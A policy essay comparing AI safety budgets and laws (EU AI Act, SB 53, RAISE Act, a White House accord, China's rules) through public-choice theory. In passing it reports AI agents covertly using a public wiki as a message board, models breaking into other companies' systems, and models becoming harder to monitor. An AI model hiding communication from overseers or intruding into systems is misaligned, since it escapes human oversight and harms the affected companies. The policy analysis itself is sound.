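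Differences between the two systems of government probably explain some of the delay. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally pass the Budget it announces, while an American president has to persuade two chambers, which could not agree on any full budget for much of 2026. Unlucky timing matters less over several years, so the budgets for fiscal 2027 and 2028 will be a better test of whether Congress responds to incidents.

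### Companies and a nuclear regulator

Technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, mostly for AI. If the total were $300 billion, CAISI would have $1 for every $20,000 of it. This ratio is a poor guide to the right budget, because a model that costs ten times as much to train does not necessarily cost ten times as much to test. Political spending is perhaps a fairer comparison. To influence who would write the rules, AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on congressional races in the 2026 elections, over five times CAISI's budget for the year.

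The companies' wealth makes testing more expensive in one way, because a government that pays much less than the companies it tests will tend to lose its best testers to them. IFP assumes a salary of about $195,000 for CAISI's technical staff and says the centre would have to pay its senior researchers above the normal federal limit to compete with industry.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, has recently had a budget of a little under $1 billion a year, more than 60 times CAISI's. It has far more to do, because its staff write binding rules, inspect every power reactor in the country and can order one to shut down, whereas CAISI tests models that companies choose to share. The comparison shows what a government may spend once it has decided to license a dangerous technology, but it isn't evidence that testing AI models should cost the same.

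The commission also recovers most of its budget from fees on the nuclear industry, so it depends less on taxpayers. If six AI developers shared the cost of an $84 million centre, each would pay $14 million a year, a small expense for a leading developer. But fees would shift the cost from taxpayers, who don't notice it, to six companies that would, giving them a new reason to lobby over the centre's size and duties. The centre might also become reluctant to offend the companies that fund it.

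### Whether more money would buy more protection

None of these comparisons shows that the United States spends too little, since Britain might be spending too much and nuclear regulation might be wasteful. Under Samuelson's rule, whether US spending is too low depends on what the next dollar would achieve.

A very small reduction in risk would justify a larger budget for CAISI. Raising it from $15 million to $84 million would cost $69 million a year. If each life is valued at $13 million, the extra money would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of Americans by about one in 6 million. The lowest of the Forecasting Research Institute's estimates of that chance is 0.08% by 2030, or between one in 5,000 and one in 6,000 a year. The extra money would therefore need to remove less than a thousandth of the risk to pay for itself.

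Better tests would quite plausibly do that, but money alone might not be enough. As Transformer points out, neither federal officials nor AI companies are legally required to act on what CAISI finds. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's models days before the administration blocked them, with little apparent effect on the decision. An $84 million centre would prevent nothing if everyone ignored its findings, while a cheap rule requiring developers to fix the dangers that testers find could make even the present budget much more effective.

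## Which AI harms governments have made binding rules about

The European Union, California and New York have passed binding laws about catastrophic AI risks, although AI has never caused a catastrophe. This counts against the prediction that legislators will protect identifiable victims long before possible ones. But the two American states mostly require AI companies to publish safety plans and report accidents, whereas many governments have forbidden people to make or share sexual images of others without their consent.

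| Rule | Harm | What it requires | Largest penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable models | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security or society | Testing, reducing risks, reporting incidents, securing the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, "nudification" ban | Sexual images without consent, child abuse images | Prohibition | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | December 2026 |
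| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Faulty decisions about jobs, loans, policing and so on | Risk management, human oversight, records | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | Publishing a safety framework, reporting incidents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
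| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California, with faster reporting | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| US Take It Down Act | Sexual images without consent | Prohibition, and removal by platforms within 48 hours | Three years in prison | May 2025, for platforms May 2026 |
| White House accord | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, models that break into systems | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | None | Voluntary |
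| China's rules for generative AI | Content that threatens the state or public order | Security assessment and registration of public services | Suspension of the service | August 2023 |

### Europe's duties for the most capable models

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could do serious harm across a whole society. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can add other models to the group, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*.

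*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers of these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which requires them to assess loss of control alongside weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Because developers must reduce risks as well as disclose them, one that publishes an alarming test result and does nothing about it has broken the law.

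The duties have applied since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The European Commission's *Article 101* also allows the Commission to fine developers for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies covered.

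So far the Commission has mostly requested information from companies. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, says she wants to know how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, and how much access they give to outside testers (Euractiv, *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law, which protects authors and publishers, an easily identified and well-organised group. Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies obey (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*,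 2026).

In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall AI models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents they had had and what they had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

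The Commission's model evaluation unit had only 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. According to an open letter that Uuk summarises, the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and the EU should build the capacity to check them.

The law's wording also makes enforcement harder. In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been using a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when. A court may have to decide whether a few weeks is an "undue delay".

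### A delay and a ban in the same law

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. According to the National Law Review, these systems now have until December 2027 to comply instead of August 2026. AI built into products such as medical devices has until August 2028. But *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls it misleading to say only that the EU delayed the Act, because the amendment also added two prohibitions and left every duty already in force unchanged.

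One of the new bans covers AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), which is more than twice the maximum for a developer that neglects a systemic risk.

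The Commission's original proposal contained neither ban. Several governments and groups in the European Parliament asked for them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, to digitally undress others in photographs, including children. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the Parliament, then led the push for the bans while steering the Omnibus through, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. Wilson's theory explains this well, because the bans followed a scandal with victims who were easy to picture and a politician ready to act for them. The bans took effect less than a year after the scandal.

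The delay is harder to explain. Someone who loses a job offer because of a faulty hiring program is also alive and identifiable, but must wait another 16 months for protection, while the duties concerning possible catastrophes stayed on schedule. One reason may be that rejected applicants rarely find out that a program made the mistake. Another may be that the high-risk duties would cost thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers money, while the duties for the most capable models mainly affect a few foreign companies, which employ relatively few European voters.

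Public choice theory also predicted that rules would weaken where a few firms bear the cost. Instead, the rules that weakened were those whose costs were spread over many firms. Olson's reasoning can explain this if European trade associations had already organised those firms, but that explanation comes after the fact.

European legislators' decision to delay the high-risk duties also affects protection against gradual loss of human influence. These duties require developers to design their systems so that people can oversee them and overrule the systems' decisions. This requirement is probably the closest any major law comes to protecting against handing too many decisions to AI.

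The new bans have not yet achieved much. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported on 3 December, the day after they took effect, that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. A day is too short for a fair test, but authorities may find it hard to reach anonymous site owners abroad. National authorities are responsible for much of the policing of individual AI systems, and *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact about it. The Commission may find it easier to enforce its rules on OpenAI, which has a known address and could lose European customers.

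### California and New York

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and required them to have a way to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it applied only to the largest models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the first of its kind in the country.

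California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. They must summarise their risk assessments before releasing a new model, and every three months they must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law's text, published by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without human supervision, and models "evading the control" of their developers or users.

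Each company writes its own framework, so one that promises little can easily comply. Publishing the frameworks still has some value because customers, journalists and rivals can compare the promises. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

The duty to report incidents has a larger gap. Developers must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in danger. But loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model broke into another company's computers and injured nobody, its developer would probably not have to report it, unless the model had deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. Most of the intrusions of 2026 looked harmless in this way, but governments could learn from such near misses.

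Amendments to the bill created that gap. An analysis by the California Legislature lists amendments that narrowed the definitions of several kinds of incident to cover only those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. According to the California Assembly, an earlier version also required companies to hire auditors from 2030, but the final law does not. One change broadened the law by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50.

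New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and copied most of California's definitions. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

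New York did keep some stricter terms. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office can write further rules on reporting and publication (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office could therefore strengthen the law without another vote in the legislature, although the companies it regulates can lobby it too.

In both states, the duties that would have cost leading developers the most disappeared between the first version and the final law, as public choice theory predicts. Companies lobbied over these bills, but lobbying may not have caused the changes. A governor might reasonably refuse to sign a prohibition if nobody could say what an "unreasonable" risk was.

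The penalties are small for large AI developers. A developer with $50 billion in annual turnover could owe the EU up to $1.5 billion for neglecting a systemic risk. In California it could owe $1 million for each violation. If keeping a promise in its framework cost $5 million, a company that cared only about California's fine would break it even if it were certain to be caught. California's law therefore mainly deters violations by companies that fear bad publicity, lawsuits or stricter laws.

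### The White House accord

The United States has no general federal law limiting catastrophic risks from AI models. Instead, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It calls for each company to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

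The accord addresses the incidents of 2026 more directly than SB 53 does, because it asks companies to ensure their models do not break into systems in unintended ways. It also asks for outside audits, which California dropped. But Trump called the accord only "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "a start".

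In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. No regulator can fine a company that misses these dates. The promises may still have some effect, because the administration showed earlier in the year that it was willing to block or delay models. The administration also obtained them within weeks, while SB 53 became law only on a second attempt, after a veto.

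### Bills that would override state laws

Trump has also tried to remove the state laws. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge those that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so he also told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would. He told them to leave state laws on child safety in place but made no such exception for laws on catastrophic risk, as one would expect if identifiable victims have more political weight than possible ones.

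In Congress, Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the bill on CAISI, has drafted a broader bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Roll Call, the draft would override many state AI laws, write CAISI into law and add provisions on the safety of the most capable models.

The theory of public goods gives a respectable argument for replacing state laws with a federal law that protects people at least as well. A catastrophe would not stop at a state border, so a state that weighs only its own residents' interests will regulate too little. Complying with fifty sets of rules also costs companies more than complying with one. A bill that overrode SB 53 without putting anything comparable in its place would remove protection without solving any free-rider problem.

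California's SB 53 already lets companies follow federal rules on reporting incidents instead of the state's own, provided the federal rules are at least as strict and the state has designated them. That should satisfy a company that only wants to avoid duplicate paperwork.

Catastrophic risk is also a small part of state AI regulation. California alone passed more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or deception of consumers. An override aimed at those laws could also void the few that address catastrophic risk, even if that was not its purpose.

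### China's rules

China regulated generative AI before any of these governments did. Since January 2023, companies offering software that alters faces or voices have had to tell users to get consent from the people they depict. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots and similar services to the public have had to exclude content that endangers national security or the socialist system. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

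China's rules are stricter than American ones in that officials can keep a service off the market, but they were written mainly to control speech. The Chinese government sees a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party as a danger to itself, so it has a strong motive to act early, even without pressure from voters. Its guidance on loss of control of AI, in a national AI safety framework, is voluntary.

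This may change. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The resulting law could still be mostly about content. A duty to test models for dangerous abilities before companies use them internally would be better evidence that the government is regulating to prevent catastrophe, since a model that only company staff can use doesn't threaten censorship.

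### Whether identifiable victims came first

How long governments took to respond depends on the starting date. Sexual deepfakes became widely known in December 2017, when journalists reported that a Reddit user was putting actresses' faces into pornography. For AI catastrophe, a reasonable starting date is May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

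| Harm | Rule | Time from alarm to legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | Virginia's criminal law, July 2019 | 1 year 7 months |
| Sexual images | US Take It Down Act, May 2025 | 7 years 5 months |
| Sexual images | EU ban on nudification systems, December 2026 | 9 years |
| AI catastrophe | EU duties for the most capable models, August 2025 | 2 years 2 months |
| AI catastrophe | California's SB 53, January 2026 | 2 years 7 months |
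| AI catastrophe | New York's RAISE Act, January 2027 | 3 years 7 months |

The rules on catastrophe came faster than the rules on fakes, other than Virginia's law. But these intervals are too sensitive to the starting date to settle the question. Counting from December 2014, when Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race, the EU took more than ten years. Access to the technology also matters, since few people could make a convincing fake in 2017 and almost anyone could by 2025.

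The dates of the laws are firmer evidence, and they mostly support the prediction. Virginia outlawed sharing sexual deepfakes six years before any government had binding rules on catastrophic AI risk. South Korea followed in 2020 and Britain in 2024, and most American states now have similar laws. But few governments have binding rules on catastrophic risk. Besides the EU and the two American states, South Korea requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks, though it has put off fines for at least a year.

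The EU, with 27 countries and about 450 million people, is the exception, because the prediction got the order wrong there. The prediction would fail if enforceable limits on loss of control came first or spread as fast. The Commission could enforce the EU's duties for the most capable models four months before the nudification bans took effect. The EU had told its members in 2024 to make sharing sexual deepfakes a crime, but it gave them until June 2027 to do so.

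Some rules also fall between disclosure and prohibition. California and New York rely on disclosure, but the EU requires developers to reduce the risk itself. The nudification ban is partly a duty to take precautions. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that a company may sell a general image generator as long as it has "adequate technical safeguards" against misuse. Regulators will have to decide what is adequate, just as they will for the safety of the most capable models.

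No major law on catastrophic AI risk covers all five dangers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exclude risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. The AI Act forbids some kinds of surveillance, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, so European governments have accepted some limits on themselves, but no government has passed a law that would stop a head of state from building an army of perfectly obedient machines.

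### Why some governments acted before a catastrophe

A determined politician pushed for each of the American laws. Scott Wiener, a state senator, wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Alex Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act. Wilson expected such politicians to need a scandal, but neither had one. This is some evidence against the theory, but Wiener's efforts alone cannot explain the result, because his first bill failed and his second passed. The two bills also differed in how much they required of companies.

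SB 53 was easy to obey. The legislature noted in the law's text that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so for them the law mostly turned an existing habit into a duty. It put the same duty on rivals who had been less open. Peltzman's version of the theory predicts a law like this, since a mild rule attracts little opposition.

Low costs also help to explain why one state would regulate for everyone's benefit. In the imaginary example of six AI firms, the full rule cost $6 billion and was worth $20.4 billion to Americans, while the milder reporting rule cost $0.5 billion and was worth $5 billion. California has about 11.5% of the population. If the benefits are spread evenly, its residents would gain $2.3 billion from the full rule, far less than the firms would pay, but about $575 million from the reporting rule, slightly more than its cost. A state government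 that counted only the benefits to Californians would therefore reject the full rule and pass the reporting rule. New Yorkers would gain only about $300 million from the reporting rule, but once firms were complying in California, doing the same in New York would cost them little extra.

The same arithmetic suggests a stricter law in the EU. At $60 each, 450 million Europeans would gain $27 billion from the full rule, and most of the $6 billion cost would fall on foreign shareholders. The EU is also too large a market for most AI companies to give up, so it can make them comply. A country of 5 million people that passed the same law might lose access to the newest models. Free riding is less of a problem when a government is large enough to gain from acting alone and foreigners bear much of the cost.

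Hosting the AI industry seems to make regulating it both easier and harder. California's courts can reach companies based there, and its legislators can call on local experts, but those companies also provide jobs and tax revenue. The EU has few leading developers and the strictest rules, while California has many and milder rules. The federal government, which worries about losing a race with China, has relied on promises. Three cases cannot prove a pattern, and the EU regulates most things more strictly than the United States does.

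This reasoning doesn't require legislators to be selfish. They may have acted because they believed the danger was real. Most voters say they want AI regulated, and supporting a cheap law against a catastrophe carries little political risk. The theory is weakened only if its proponents have to treat such legislators as exceptions every time they succeed.

### Harms that are hard to define

Governments may have prohibited sexual images made without consent because these are easier to define, rather than because their victims have more political influence. A court can identify the person in an image and ask whether that person agreed. To prohibit a model that might escape control, legislators would have to say how likely an escape must be and who decides. Hochul's complaint about the RAISE Act was largely about this difficulty, and it would have been fair even if no company had lobbied her.

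These laws use computing operations and revenue as criteria because legislators can define a large model even when they cannot define a dangerous one. Legislators can then ask the developers of large models to explain what they are doing. A government that did not know where to set the limits might well start by requiring disclosure, learn from the reports and prohibit things later. On this view, SB 53 is a sensible first step. The objection is that its drafters narrowed the incident reports from which the state was supposed to learn.

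A rule that is easy to define but protects only potential victims would help distinguish between the two explanations. Requiring DNA suppliers to check orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers is such a rule. It would be about as simple to write as a ban on nudification apps, and many suppliers already do these checks. The American government first published guidance on screening in 2010, but fifteen years later no federal law required every supplier to screen.
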